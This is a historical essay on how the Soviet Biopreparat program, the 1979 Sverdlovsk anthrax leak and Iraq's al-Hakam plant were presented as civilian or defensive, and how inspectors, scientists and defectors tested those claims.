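One objection in the Russian press in 1992 was that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused many more cases near the compound than farther away. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud widens as it drifts. They calculated that exposure along the cloud's center line fell 40-fold between 0.3 and 3 km from the source, while exposure summed across its width fell only 4-fold. At 3 km the cloud was less concentrated but about ten times as wide as at 0.3 km, so it could pass over many more people.

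The number of cases also depended on where people were at the time, and nobody knows this for the roughly 15,000 residents of Compounds 19 and 32. The official list includes five residents of each, but the team did no interviews in Compound 19, so it could not check whether others had died there. The calculation removes a reason to reject Compound 19 as the source, but it is only weak evidence that the compound was the source. The strip is better evidence because it begins at the compound.

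Other places in the strip could in principle have been the source. In 1992 the team heard a rumor that people had burned suspect meat at the ceramics factory, and smoke from such a fire could conceivably have carried spores. But many of the victims were in the two military compounds north of the factory. The wind on 2 April came from the north, so it would have carried anything released at the factory away from the compounds.

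The lack of young victims is harder to explain. No patient was under 24, and only two women were under 40, although the affected area had schools and nothing suggested a shortage of children in the district. The study called this unexplained. Perhaps few children were in the path of the cloud. Older people may also have been more susceptible, which might explain the absence of young people in the earlier Russian village epidemics too. Contaminated meat does not explain the pattern any better, because children also eat meat, unless families did reserve all of it for the hardest-working adult.

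Some documents also mention animal deaths that seem too early to have been caused by the release. One records the forced slaughter of a sheep at Rudniy, one of the six villages, on 28 March, and another records the death of a sheep at Abramovo on 3 April. The team found no documented diagnosis of anthrax for either animal. Only the first date comes before the release, and even if that sheep had anthrax, the case could have been unrelated to the outbreak in the city, because the region had averaged about five animal outbreaks a year for three decades.

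### The genetic evidence

*PCR analysis of tissue samples from the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax victims* (Jackson, Hugh-Jones and colleagues, 1998) reports DNA tests on preserved tissue from 11 of the dead. Samples from all 11 contained the genes that anthrax needs to cause disease, which confirmed the diagnosis. The tests also found at least four versions of a stretch of DNA that varies between strains, although any single strain has only one. A mixture of strains would be strange in an outbreak that began with one bad lot of feed, so the finding seemed to strengthen the case for a laboratory source.

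Later work made the mixture less certain. Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues (2008), in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, noted that one version had dominated in 9 of the 13 samples. With a newer marker, they found a single variant in every sample that gave a clear result. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, recovered nearly the whole genome from two victims. They found no mixture in those two, though they could not rule one out in the others. They also found no sign that anyone had engineered the strain, which looked like a wild strain from Russia.

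That finding does little to separate the two explanations. A wild strain would be expected in infected meat, but also in a weapons program that had taken its strain from nature and altered it as little as possible, which is how Sahl and colleagues think the Soviet military worked. The case for an airborne leak therefore still depends on the autopsies, addresses and wind records.

### Yeltsin's statement and later denials

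Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. On 27 May 1992, as president of Russia, he told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that he had asked Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, to investigate the outbreak. He said the KGB later "admitted that our military developments were the cause". Meselson's team left for Russia within days.

Yeltsin had little to gain by inventing a confession for his own army, although he may have been glad to make clear that the fault was not his. But he released no documents and did not say how the disease had spread. In a letter to Lederberg that June, the American arms-control scholar Steinbruner (1992) wrote that if the KGB had said the disease spread through the air, the Soviet physicians who toured America in 1988 had probably misrepresented the facts. If the KGB had not said this, the physicians' account might have been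 accurate but incomplete, for instance if the military had somehow infected livestock and people had then eaten the meat. The autopsies soon made that second possibility very hard to believe.

Other Russian officials contradicted the president within months. General Valentin Yevstigneyev, who ran Russia's biological defense, and General Anatoly Kuntsevich, who headed Yeltsin's committee on chemical and biological disarmament, both doubted that the infection had come from Compound 19. Kuntsevich's committee promised an investigation but had published no results when the study appeared in *Science* in November 1994.

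In 2001, Petrov and colleagues offered a new explanation in *Biological Subversive Activity in the Urals*, blaming anthrax strains from South Africa and North America for nearly 50 deaths. In 2008, Okinaka and colleagues used better genetic markers to show that the Sverdlovsk strain belonged to a group found mainly in Europe and parts of Asia. This corrected a 1999 analysis that had briefly seemed to give the North American half of the claim some support, because it put most of the tissue samples in a related group named after western North America. The 2016 genome placed the strain close to a Russian vaccine strain.

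The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* reports that Russia treats the cause as an open question and that some officials still blame tainted meat. But the *Science* study relied on a list of victims that came from the Russian state, which used it to pay compensation.

### What the study left open

The 1994 study did not establish what people at Compound 19 had been doing with anthrax or why it escaped. Officials at the site told Russian journalists in the early 1990s that they had been developing a better vaccine in 1979 and knew of no leak. The map and wind evidence refutes the claim about the leak but not the one about the vaccine, since spores from a vaccine laboratory would have drifted over the same streets. The Biological Weapons Convention permits work on vaccines, so an accident during such work, though a scandal, would not necessarily have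 breached the treaty.

According to an insider's account published in 1999, as Leitenberg retells it, Compound 19 was producing large quantities of anthrax for weapons, and the spores escaped after a lapse in routine maintenance between two shifts. There was no explosion, although *Possev* had reported one in 1980 and a former US health official repeated the mistake to a congressional committee in 2024. This account depends on the word of people inside the program. Anyone can check the wind readings, but outsiders had no comparable physical record of what the work was for.

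## How Biopreparat passed as civilian and how it was exposed

Compound 19 was openly a military site, so Soviet officials could refuse to discuss it. Biopreparat could not rely on silence, because its institutes recruited graduates from the best universities and its factories sold medicines. It needed a stated purpose that employees, neighbors and foreign governments would all accept. That explanation held until one of its own institute directors left the country in 1989.

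### A weapons program under a civilian ministry

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist, did more than any other scientist to create the program. He was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, and he feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West. Zilinskas recounts that Ovchinnikov wrote to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to use modern biotechnology to develop weapons.

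Several former weapons scientists later said that Ovchinnikov had no interest in weapons and wanted political power and money for the scientists he favored. In a remark that may be apocryphal, he said party leaders would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". If the remark reflects his motives, he planned to mix real science with weapons work from the beginning, and the science was not added later as a disguise.

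Zilinskas dates the top-secret edict that ordered Biopreparat's creation to 1971, while Smithson dates the decree that established it to 1973. Both can be right if the government took two years to carry out the order. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention between those dates, in April 1972.

In 1974 the government issued another edict, to speed up the use of biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. The edict gave the new institutes a civilian reason to exist. The Defense Intelligence Agency later noticed the heavy spending on biotechnology that began that year and suspected weapons work. The agency was right, but a country trying to catch up in medicine would also have spent heavily.

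On paper, just under 40 Biopreparat facilities reported to the ministry for the medical and microbiological industries. Their funding came from the 15th Directorate of the Ministry of Defense, which the army's General Staff had created to run the new program. According to Smithson, the directorate also supplied most of Biopreparat's staff and supervised its work. A secret council, nominally part of the Academy of Sciences, advised on the program. The KGB guarded the sites and spied on the workers. Officials referred to biological weapons as "special problems".

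Much of what Biopreparat told outsiders was therefore true. Many of its facilities did make veterinary and pharmaceutical products for Soviet and foreign customers, and a visitor who asked could have met those customers. Its claims were false about who paid for the institutes and why. The best way to check would have been to look at the accounts, but no outsider could see the accounts of a Soviet ministry.

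### What the staff believed

Biopreparat also had to deceive its own employees. Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred former Soviet weapons scientists, describes four levels of secrecy. Most recruits started at the first level, in ordinary-sounding jobs studying how viruses or bacteria cause disease. They were not allowed to talk to scientists in neighboring laboratories, and they noticed that nearby buildings had unusual security.

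Managers told scientists at the second level that the work was for defense against an aggressive American weapons program. Scientists at the third level learned that it was offensive. People at the fourth level knew about particular weapons and some of the connections between them. Everyone signed a promise of secrecy at each level. One scientist vomited within minutes of learning that the work was connected with weapons.

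The defensive explanation was a second cover story. A bright researcher who no longer believed in the civilian purpose could accept it without concluding that the work was wrong. The KGB reinforced it with briefings on American weapons research. All the former scientists from secret laboratories whom Zilinskas and his co-author interviewed had attended these briefings, and some found them a crude appeal to patriotism.

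The briefings were false, since President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive program in 1969. In August 1972 four Soviet officials toured the old American laboratories, which the government was converting for cancer research. Health Minister Boris Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial.

Scientists at the army's institutes knew about the Biological Weapons Convention, but former Biopreparat staff say nobody told them about it. When *Pravda* reported in 1975 that the treaty had come into force, it did not print Article I, which contains the ban. A Biopreparat researcher could therefore have known that the work was for weapons but not that it was illegal.

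At Vector, Biopreparat's large virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of 4,200 employees had clearance to know that the work was offensive. An inspector interviewing ten employees at random would have had about a 7% chance of meeting one of them. But many of the others had guessed. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, later remarked that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for. These employees could have described guarded buildings and odd rules, but they could not safely resign, let alone speak to a foreigner.

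Even senior managers knew little about decisions above them. According to Zilinskas, the program was more secret than nuclear weapons because the treaty was about to make it illegal. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed senior Soviet military planners and analysts for a two-volume study of strategy, but the words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in it. So silence from well-placed insiders was poor evidence that no program existed.

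### How large the program was

Smithson gives a total of about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians at 40 to 50 facilities. Of these, roughly 30,000 worked for Biopreparat, 15,000 for the 15th Directorate and 10,000 for the Ministry of Agriculture, which developed weapons against crops and livestock. That leaves about 10,000 for the other ministries and the Academy of Sciences.

Counts of sites are less consistent. Smithson lists just under 40 Biopreparat facilities, about a dozen military institutes, six agricultural sites, five Academy institutes and about a dozen run by the Ministry of Health. These add up to more than 70. The counts probably differ because sources disagree about what belongs to a weapons program. Some factories made ordinary products in peacetime and would have switched to weapons only in a war, and some institutes did a little contract research alongside much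 other work.

These estimates also share sources. Smithson relies heavily on the memoir of Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, and on works from the 1990s. Few historians doubt that the Soviet biological weapons program was the largest ever, but a figure such as 65,000 could be wrong by many thousands.

### What the Soviet Union declared

When the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, a Soviet diplomat announced that his country had no biological weapons and was doing nothing that the treaty banned. The treaty required no regular reports, and its members didn't set up an annual exchange of information, called confidence-building measures, until 1987. The commitment to take part is political rather than legal, and nobody checks the submissions.

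Under Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the country from 1985, the Soviet Union took part in the exchange, which began in 1987, but acknowledged only a defensive program. It left out its stocks of agents, its production lines and the offensive work at Biopreparat. According to Smithson, Gorbachev approved a five-year, billion-dollar plan in 1987 to develop new agents and build two production facilities.

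Outsiders learn little from an unchecked declaration, because a cheating state will fill in the form much as an honest one would. They don't learn much from a missing declaration either. In its yearly review of arms control compliance, the U.S. State Department (2025) reported just over 110 submissions in 2024. The treaty had 186 members at the time, so about two in five submitted nothing, and most of those surely have no weapons program. North Korea reported in 1990 that it had nothing relevant to declare and has not submitted a form since. The State Department believes the country has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s.

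Declarations can still be useful later, because a state that has put a false answer in writing cannot easily claim that it forgot to mention something. This only works if someone knows independently what the form should have contained.

### What intelligence could see before 1989

American satellites could photograph the program's buildings but not the work inside them. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which had one of the largest production plants, analysts could make out bunkers, but the outside of the buildings otherwise gave little hint of what they held. The Soviet Union also covered more than eight million square miles, so analysts first had to know where to look.

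American analysts sometimes looked for the wrong features. Aerial photographs from 1957 showed a military installation on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, which was the main Soviet open-air test site for biological weapons. In a 1965 report, analysts still did not conclude that it was one. The grids on the ground were small and unlike those at American test ranges, the airstrip was simple, and the site was only three miles downwind of an inhabited island. The analysts had assumed that a Soviet test site would resemble an American one and would not be so close to people's homes.

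By the 1980s, intelligence agencies had identified at least seven military facilities and the secret council that supervised the program. They also suspected, partly from articles in scientific journals, that Soviet scientists were using genetic engineering. Many officials were unconvinced. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's head of arms control, said the estimates "went beyond the evidence too many times".

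Western governments had another reason to doubt that a weapons program existed: British and American officials generally assumed that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones. The assumption seemed sensible, and some Soviet officers had made the same argument in the late 1960s. Anyone who held it thought a program unlikely from the start, so ambiguous photographs could do little to persuade them.

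### What Vladimir Pasechnik knew

Vladimir Pasechnik directed the Institute of Ultra Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad, one of Biopreparat's main research institutes. He defected to Britain in October 1989. (Smithson gives this date, but Zilinskas gives March.) He was the first senior person to leave the program, and British officials questioned him for months.

He had run part of Biopreparat for years, so he could describe his own institute's work and how the organization fitted together. He could say that the army directed the work and that its purpose was offensive, which contradicted both the civilian explanation and the defensive one. His account also gave the British and American governments the names of places they could ask to see.

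He knew much less about why the program existed or how the army meant to use the weapons. He had never read Ovchinnikov's memorandum and described it from what friends at the Academy of Sciences had told him. He also suggested that military plans might include secret attacks on cities. Zilinskas explains that Biopreparat scientists picked up such information from military colleagues, at work or while relaxing. The scientists' opinions on strategy therefore deserve less weight than their accounts of their own laboratories.

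A government relying on one defector has to consider that he may be exaggerating, since a defector with important secrets can expect better treatment. Pasechnik's information was valuable mainly because others could check it. If he had lied about an institute's purpose, a visit might have exposed the lie.

### The protests to Gorbachev

In May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest in Moscow. Their governments wanted to settle the matter without publicity. That month Lev Zaikov, the party secretary responsible for the defense industry, sent Gorbachev a three-page memorandum about the program. The memorandum included some false information and alleged that the United States had a program too.

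Biopreparat, the accused organisation, wrote the official reply with the commission that oversaw Soviet weapons projects. Alibek took it to the Foreign Ministry. By Alibek's account, Deputy Foreign Minister Viktor Karpov said he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

President George H. W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and their foreign ministers repeatedly raised the subject with Gorbachev. He first promised to find out and later said that there were no such weapons. He may have been poorly informed about details, because the KGB and the army controlled the information he received. But after Zaikov's memorandum and the 1987 plan, which he had signed, he could hardly have believed that nothing was going on.

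Britain and the United States kept the dispute private to avoid weakening Gorbachev. He was negotiating large cuts in other weapons, Eastern Europe had just broken away, and his opponents at home were gaining strength. As a result, scientists outside government, including those still studying the Sverdlovsk deaths, did not know what Pasechnik had revealed.

### The visits of January 1991

Soviet officials began preparing for foreign inspectors before Pasechnik left. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing how to get rid of stocks and weapon-filling lines, because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring inspectors into the country. The army and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, and research on new agents continued.

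After the protests, the Politburo agreed to invite British and American experts to selected sites. Smithson writes that staff cleaned the buildings, hid whatever they could move and memorized cover stories. In a separate document, Gorbachev ordered weapons development and production to resume after the visitors left.

The first visits took place in January 1991, and others followed in 1993 and 1994. The experts saw seven sites in all: Pasechnik's old institute and Vector, a center for bacterial research at Obolensk, an immunology institute at Lyubuchany, a veterinary virus institute at Pokrov, and chemical plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk.

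Built-in equipment was harder to hide than papers and cultures. Across the seven sites, the visitors found chambers for testing airborne particles, including some built to contain explosions. They also saw unusual milling machines, buildings shielded by earth banks, and safety systems far more elaborate than the work their hosts described required. They concluded that their hosts were misrepresenting research on plague.

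The visitors also learned of research with smallpox virus. By then the World Health Organization (WHO) had approved only two laboratories to keep the virus, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow, and neither was among the seven sites.

None of this was a weapon, and how strongly each finding pointed to a weapons program depends on what else the site could have been. A military laboratory that works only on defense might also want explosion-proof test chambers, to test masks and detectors. Suppose visitors would find such chambers at 1% of civilian research institutes, 40% of these defensive laboratories and 80% of weapons institutes. Visitors would then be 80 times as likely to find them at a weapons institute as at a civilian one, but only twice as likely as at a defensive laboratory.

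The visits therefore seriously weakened the claim that Biopreparat was civilian. They did less to weaken the fallback claim that its work was defensive, which the Soviet Union had already made in its declarations. To disprove that claim, the visitors needed evidence about plans, production or orders, and the hosts had removed as much of it as they could.

### The admissions of 1992 and Ken Alibek

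In December 1991 a Soviet team began a return visit to American sites. The Soviet Union collapsed before the team got home. Military leaders then asked Alibek and other senior weapons scientists for reports that would help persuade Boris Yeltsin, president of the new Russia, to continue the program and keep it secret.

Yeltsin, by contrast, acknowledged in January 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty, and he promised to close the program. He followed this with a decree in April and deep budget cuts. But he assigned the decree to a committee under General Anatoly Kuntsevich, who later cast doubt on the military origin of the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

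The forms that Russia submitted that year undercut him. By 1992 the annual exchange also covered past offensive programs. Russia acknowledged one but stated that it had never achieved anything of military importance because its methods, equipment and materials were poor. This new claim was well chosen, because outsiders already knew that a program had existed but few could judge how well it had worked.

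Britain and the United States pressed Russia for more, helped by another defector from Pasechnik's institute. In September 1992 the three governments met in Moscow and issued the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia again admitted the violation and promised to open sites, eventually including military ones. On 14 September Gregory Berdennikov, a deputy foreign minister, said the offensive program had run "from 1946 until March of 1992".

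Those dates are the strongest evidence against the cover story because they came from the government with the most to lose by admitting them, and they cover the whole period in which the Soviet Union was declaring a purely defensive program. They also mean that offensive work was still going on when foreign experts toured the institutes in January 1991.

Alibek, a military doctor, defected in the autumn of 1992. His post as deputy director had given him access to information about the entire program, access that Pasechnik never had. His first American questioners were slow to believe him. One scientist from the US Army's infectious disease institute called his account of altered microbes "sheer fantasy", since nobody could see why an army would want to make a deadly disease deadlier. The questioners began to take Alibek seriously after a veteran of the old American weapons program joined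 the sessions.

Intelligence agencies that had earlier drawn conclusions beyond their evidence later neglected witnesses. Serguei Popov, who had worked on some of Biopreparat's most advanced projects, had been in the United States for eight years before intelligence officials questioned him. Even then, they mainly wanted to know whether former Soviet institutes might sell their knowledge to other countries.

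### Which of the defectors' claims held up

Independent sources support much of what the defectors said about Biopreparat's purpose. Vitaly Kataev, who worked for Zaikov, kept Central Committee documents that show the Politburo discussing the program in the 1980s. Scientists who stayed in Russia later described their work in memoirs and interviews. They had less to gain than the defectors from impressing a Western government, although some may have wanted to improve their reputations.

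Stepnogorsk's location also helped expose Biopreparat, because after 1991 the town belonged to independent Kazakhstan, which let American specialists in to dismantle the plant. Building 221 held ten fermenters, each four stories high, which confirmed Alibek's description of a plant with enormous capacity.

The CIA and the Pentagon had concluded that Alibek exaggerated how much agent the country could make or did make in a year. The Stepnogorsk visits suggest that he was closer to the truth than they were about capacity, but the visits do not show how much agent the country actually made, because some of these plants were meant to start production in a war.

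In his most alarming claim, Alibek wrote that a 1988 decision had assigned smallpox and plague to the SS-18, a large intercontinental missile with several warheads. He had not mentioned this when American officials questioned him, and American intelligence does not believe that such a weapon existed. Smithson repeats the claim as fact. Alibek had run factories, not missile forces, so being right about Stepnogorsk does not make him a reliable source on missiles.

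| Claim | Evidence from elsewhere | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The army directed Biopreparat, and its purpose was offensive | Central Committee papers, other former staff, Russia's admissions in 1992 | Confirmed |
| Stepnogorsk had a huge production capacity | American visits to the plant | Confirmed |
| Researchers created hybrid viruses | Vector's director admitted making some, based on a vaccine virus | Partly confirmed |
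| The country made many tons of agent every year | The CIA and the Pentagon thought the amounts exaggerated | Disputed |
| The army adopted genetically altered agents as weapons | Smithson accepts this for some bacteria; other specialists think the stocks held only older types | Disputed |
| SS-18 missiles were to carry smallpox and plague | None, and American intelligence rejects it | Doubtful |

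Almost all the witnesses came from the civilian side. Zilinskas notes that the military officers and officials who ran the program have never spoken about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Documents from that time also remain secret, apart from a few that have leaked. So outsiders know a good deal about what Biopreparat's laboratories did and very little about what the army intended to do with the results. When asked about likely targets, many of the scientists guessed China.

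### Why the visits stopped

The Trilateral Statement gave each side the right to visit the other's sites, which British officials had opposed. This seemingly fair arrangement let Russia set conditions for its cooperation. From late 1993, Russian negotiators insisted that all three governments agree on detailed rules and definitions before anyone entered a military site. They argued that the lack of such rules had led visitors to make false accusations after earlier trips. They also asked to see American military medical laboratories in other countries.

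Both demands had some basis, since inspections need rules and the United States did have such laboratories. But the talks went on until 1996 without gaining access to a single Russian military institute, and the last visits took place in 1994. Smithson thinks Britain and the United States never applied enough political or economic pressure. They were dealing with Yeltsin on other matters, including the safety of thousands of nuclear weapons, and he was losing control of his officials. He had promised to dismiss several of the generals behind the weapons program but never did.

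Foreigners saw seven sites, about a tenth of those on Smithson's list. The army's main institutes, at Kirov, Sergiyev Posad and Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), have stayed closed. The visitors had chosen to begin with Biopreparat because they had the best information about it and because its claim to be civilian gave them an argument for going in. As a result, they mostly examined the part of the program that was already collapsing for lack of money.

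Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials went back to calling the Soviet program defensive. According to the State Department, Russia has also made it a crime to disclose information about the program. The law makes future defectors less likely. Few Russians now speak about the program, but their silence is weaker evidence because they would risk prison by speaking.

### The present dispute

The State Department's April 2025 review, which covers 2024, concludes that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and is breaking Articles I and II of the treaty. Article II required it to destroy its old stocks and equipment or turn them to peaceful uses. The department believes Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet program. The department's April 2021 review stated the main finding in almost the same words, as quoted by NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the US National Defense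 University.

The published evidence has three main parts:

- Russia has never documented how it closed the Soviet program, and its military institutes remain shut to outsiders.
- In its annual declarations, Russia has consistently reported "nothing new to declare" about its defensive research. The department adds that Russia has never disclosed any testing at its military sites.
- Renovation worth many millions of dollars continued in 2024 at the 48th Central Scientific Research Institute in Sergiyev Posad, where Soviet scientists once turned viruses into weapons.

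This evidence leaves Russia's innocence unproven, but it falls well short of proving guilt. A country improving its defenses against disease would also renovate an old virus institute, and satellite images cannot show what kind of work the new laboratories will do. The declarations are more suspicious, because Russia inherited a very large program and an honest account of closing it should have disclosed a great deal.

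The department presumably has secret evidence for its stronger conclusion about Russia, since it states that more information may exist at a higher classification. In the same review, it admits it has difficulty telling permitted from forbidden work in Iran, and it expresses only concern about that country. Readers who cannot see the secret evidence cannot judge whether the department's greater confidence about Russia is justified.

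Russia says it has no biological weapons and does no illegal work on them, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, a country profile from an American security organisation. American and Russian officials held no talks on the subject in 2024. That year the United States sanctioned three Russian government bodies connected with chemical and biological weapons and four companies that supported such bodies.

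Russia has also made accusations. *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes a statement by Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev, commander of Russia's biological defense troops. He cited a newly released American map of laboratories in Ukraine that had studied plague, anthrax and other diseases, and called the documents further evidence that Ukraine had violated the treaty. Public health laboratories also study these diseases, so the map, like the building work at Sergiyev Posad, does not establish a weapons program.

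The annual declarations have also become part of the dispute. *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, an analysis from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, reports that in May 2026 Russia's ambassador in Geneva accused Germany of running a military biological program in Ukraine. The council argues that Germany's failure to submit a declaration in 2026, which it describes as the first such lapse in 40 years, supports the suspicion. It concludes that without verification the treaty is turning into a forum for political accusations.

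The same problem arose on a small scale in October 2026, when an employee of an anti-plague institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, died of severe pneumonia. Russian media suspected that she had caught plague in the laboratory. WHO's *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026) says that Russian authorities denied any accident and reported that she and her contacts had tested negative for dangerous microbes. None of the contacts fell ill, but WHO still listed the lack of a confirmed diagnosis as a key uncertainty.

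*Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026) reported that officials had at first monitored nearly 200 contacts, and quoted a biodefense expert on the anti-plague institutes' history of both stopping outbreaks and supporting the Soviet weapons program. The next day, *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (Knox, 2026) reported that the US government had formally asked Moscow for more information.

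No public evidence connects the woman's death with weapons. Monitoring 200 people is a sensible precaution when doctors fear plague, even if they turn out to be wrong. An outside laboratory could test her tissue for plague, as one did for anthrax in the Sverdlovsk victims, but the results would not show what her institute was working on.

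## How Iraq presented al-Hakam as an animal feed plant

Iraq had about five months to prepare al-Hakam, a biological weapons factory, for inspection, whereas Biopreparat had sold medicines for years before foreign experts toured its institutes. The Security Council demanded an account of Iraq's weapons in April 1991, and UN inspectors first visited the plant that September. In those months Iraq came up with a civilian purpose for the plant, and over the next four years the plant did some of the civilian work Iraq had claimed for it.

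### A plant that nobody had noticed

General Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of President Saddam Hussein, ran Iraq's military industries and security services. According to UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, the inspectors' history of the Iraqi weapons programs, Iraq said he ordered the construction of al-Hakam on 24 March 1988. The code name, Project 324, came from that date. However, a purchasing logbook has three entries for Project 324 from 1987, so his order may only have settled the site for an existing plan.

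Al-Hakam occupied a 3 km by 6 km stretch of desert about 60 km southwest of Baghdad. According to UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq*, the presence of foreign contractors had exposed the purpose of Iraq's chemical weapons complex near Samarra, so Iraq kept foreign companies away from al-Hakam and ordered supplies in the names of other organizations. The first fermenters came from a veterinary vaccine laboratory and from a former feed-research plant at Taji, which the weapons program had taken over in 1987 and used for production in 1988.

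Staff at al-Hakam made botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, from early 1989 and anthrax in 1990. Iraq later said production had stopped at the end of 1990. But a former researcher told the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, that production continued until the day before the Gulf War began in January 1991.

During that war, coalition aircraft bombed Salman Pak, the program's research center, as well as a baby milk factory and the veterinary company that had supplied some of al-Hakam's fermenters. They left al-Hakam alone because nobody had identified it. UNMOVIC notes that even after the war, none of the intelligence tips that governments passed to the inspectors mentioned it.

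The inspectors heard about al-Hakam from Iraq itself. Iraq disclosed the secret plant because it did not know how much defectors had revealed, and because it had to account for imported equipment that inspectors probably knew about. Having the factory discovered later would also have looked far worse than declaring it.

Iraq had already used the feed story on foreign companies. In 1988 it tried to buy large fermenters in Europe and told the manufacturer they were for single-cell protein. It gave the delivery address as Latifiyah, a petrochemical site near al-Hakam, which kept the company's technicians away from the real plant. The manufacturer's government refused an export license, so the fermenters never arrived. But the negotiations produced genuine contracts and drawings, and in 1991 Iraq gave the inspectors a 1989 drawing of the building at Latifiyah. Such papers prove that Iraq told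 a supplier the feed story, but they do little to confirm the story because the supplier knew only what Iraq had said.

### How the explanation changed

Iraq declared in April 1991 that it had no biological weapons. In a letter of 22 May, it declared al-Hakam, describing it as a plant in preparation. From June to August, workers cleaned equipment, removed records and destroyed stocks at the sites involved in the biological weapons program, and staff rehearsed what they would tell inspectors. The UNMOVIC history covers Iraq's later explanations of the plant.

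| Date | What Iraq said the plant was for | What it had to show |
|---|---|---|
| May 1991 | Future production of vaccines or other microbial products, such as single-cell protein | Old imported equipment under repair |
| September 1991 | Single-cell protein only, with work under way since 1989 | Research reports from 1980–1983 |
| November 1991 | Enzymes, to be dried and added to animal feed | A feed project that, by Iraq's later account, had begun in mid-October |
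| April 1992 | Single-cell protein and biofertilizer, meaning bacteria that help crops obtain nitrogen | Samples from at least 26 successful runs, in amounts of up to 1 kg |
| December 1992 | Biopesticide as well, made from a bacterium that kills insects | Bacteria from an Iraqi research center at Tuwaitha |
| April 1994 | Starter cultures as well, for products such as yogurt and bread | By late 1994, trials with a dairy, breweries and a bakery |

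The longer list of products is not suspicious in itself, since a new factory with idle fermenters might well try anything that would sell. The conflicting dates are more of a problem, because a plant cannot have been both preparing to start in May 1991 and working since 1989. This too could be innocent, since the equipment arrived around the end of 1988 and managers could have counted the start in different ways.

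Iraq later said the facility had always been intended only to make single-cell protein for animal feed, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). This claim was broader and easier to test. Iraq's own letter of May 1991 had mentioned vaccines first. By saying "always", Iraq also made a claim about the plant's original purpose, which was what UNSCOM doubted.

The research reports inspectors received in September 1991 were probably genuine and most likely came from Taji, where the Ministry of Oil had opened a pilot plant in 1978–1979 to grow yeast on petroleum products. The ministry closed it in 1984 because nobody would pay for a full-scale factory during the war with Iran. UNMOVIC judged that Taji was more likely a legitimate plant that the weapons program later took over than an early weapons plant. The reports were therefore good evidence that Iraq had once wanted single-cell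 protein, but not of the purpose of al-Hakam, where construction began five years after the last report.

Iraq also had a real expert to present. Nasser Hindawi, a microbiologist, had directed the Taji project before becoming a senior adviser to the weapons program. He took charge of al-Hakam's feed project in November 1991 and could answer technical questions from experience. Rihab Taha, who had led the scientists making the weapons agents, replaced him as plant director in April 1992.

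### The civilian products

Most of al-Hakam's feed was made from brewery waste, a liquid full of spent yeast that Baghdad's breweries had been dumping into rivers or sewers. Tankers carried the liquid to al-Hakam, where workers recovered the yeast and dried it into a powder that was about 40% protein. Taha said that one important reason for the work was to avoid this pollution.

Workers recovered 4.4 tonnes of feed protein in the last three months of 1992, 9.8 tonnes in 1993 and 6.1 tonnes from January to November 1994, for a total of about 20 tonnes of real product. Only about 150 kg of it, less than 1%, was yeast they had grown in the plant's fermenters on ethanol and methanol.

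Output also fell from about 1.5 tonnes a month in late 1992 to 0.6 tonnes in 1994, while the workforce grew. Iraq estimated that the plant had almost 60 employees in 1991, about 125 in 1993 and 210 at the end of 1995. It blamed the drop in output on the breweries, which had cut production to a quarter of its pre-sanctions level, and on a dryer that lacked spare parts. Both explanations are plausible, and other Iraqi factories probably had similar troubles.

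Biopesticide was the larger business. Iraq reported making 40 to 50 tonnes a year from 1993 to 1995, including the clay that workers mixed with the bacteria. The plant sold most of it to the Military Industrial Commission, the state body that owned al-Hakam, and the commission resold it to the Ministry of Agriculture for farmers. The ministry had approved the product after trials in five provinces. Farmers disliked applying the powder to each maize plant by hand, usually with a spoon. Hindawi later said the product was unpopular and unprofitable.

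Other institutions tested the products. The agriculture college at the University of Baghdad found the feed grown on ethanol satisfactory for chickens. The Musayyab Technical Institute tested feed on fish and concluded that only the version from beer waste was suitable. Staff at al-Hakam also ran some chicken trials, though The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* reports that inspectors saw only three scrawny chickens there.

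An inspector who asked to meet al-Hakam's customers, suppliers and outside partners could therefore have met all of them. Most would have had no reason to lie, but they knew too little about the plant for their honesty to help much. The Tuwaitha scientist who developed the biopesticide, and whose center tested each batch, said he had never visited al-Hakam. He could describe the powder that arrived in his laboratory, but not what the fermenters that made it had held in 1990.

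From 1994 the plant also filed regular but careless declarations for the UN's monitoring system. Six of the microbes that inspectors listed at the site in December 1994 were of types that Iraq had to declare, but the declarations left out four of them. They also included seven microbes that Iraq had no duty to declare. None of the four omissions was an agent that Iraq later admitted using in weapons, and two had been declared at Tuwaitha. Because there were errors in both directions, the cause was probably poor paperwork rather than concealment. The forms covered what al-Hakam was doing at the time, which was mostly harmless, so Iraq had little need to falsify them.

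### The missing commercial case

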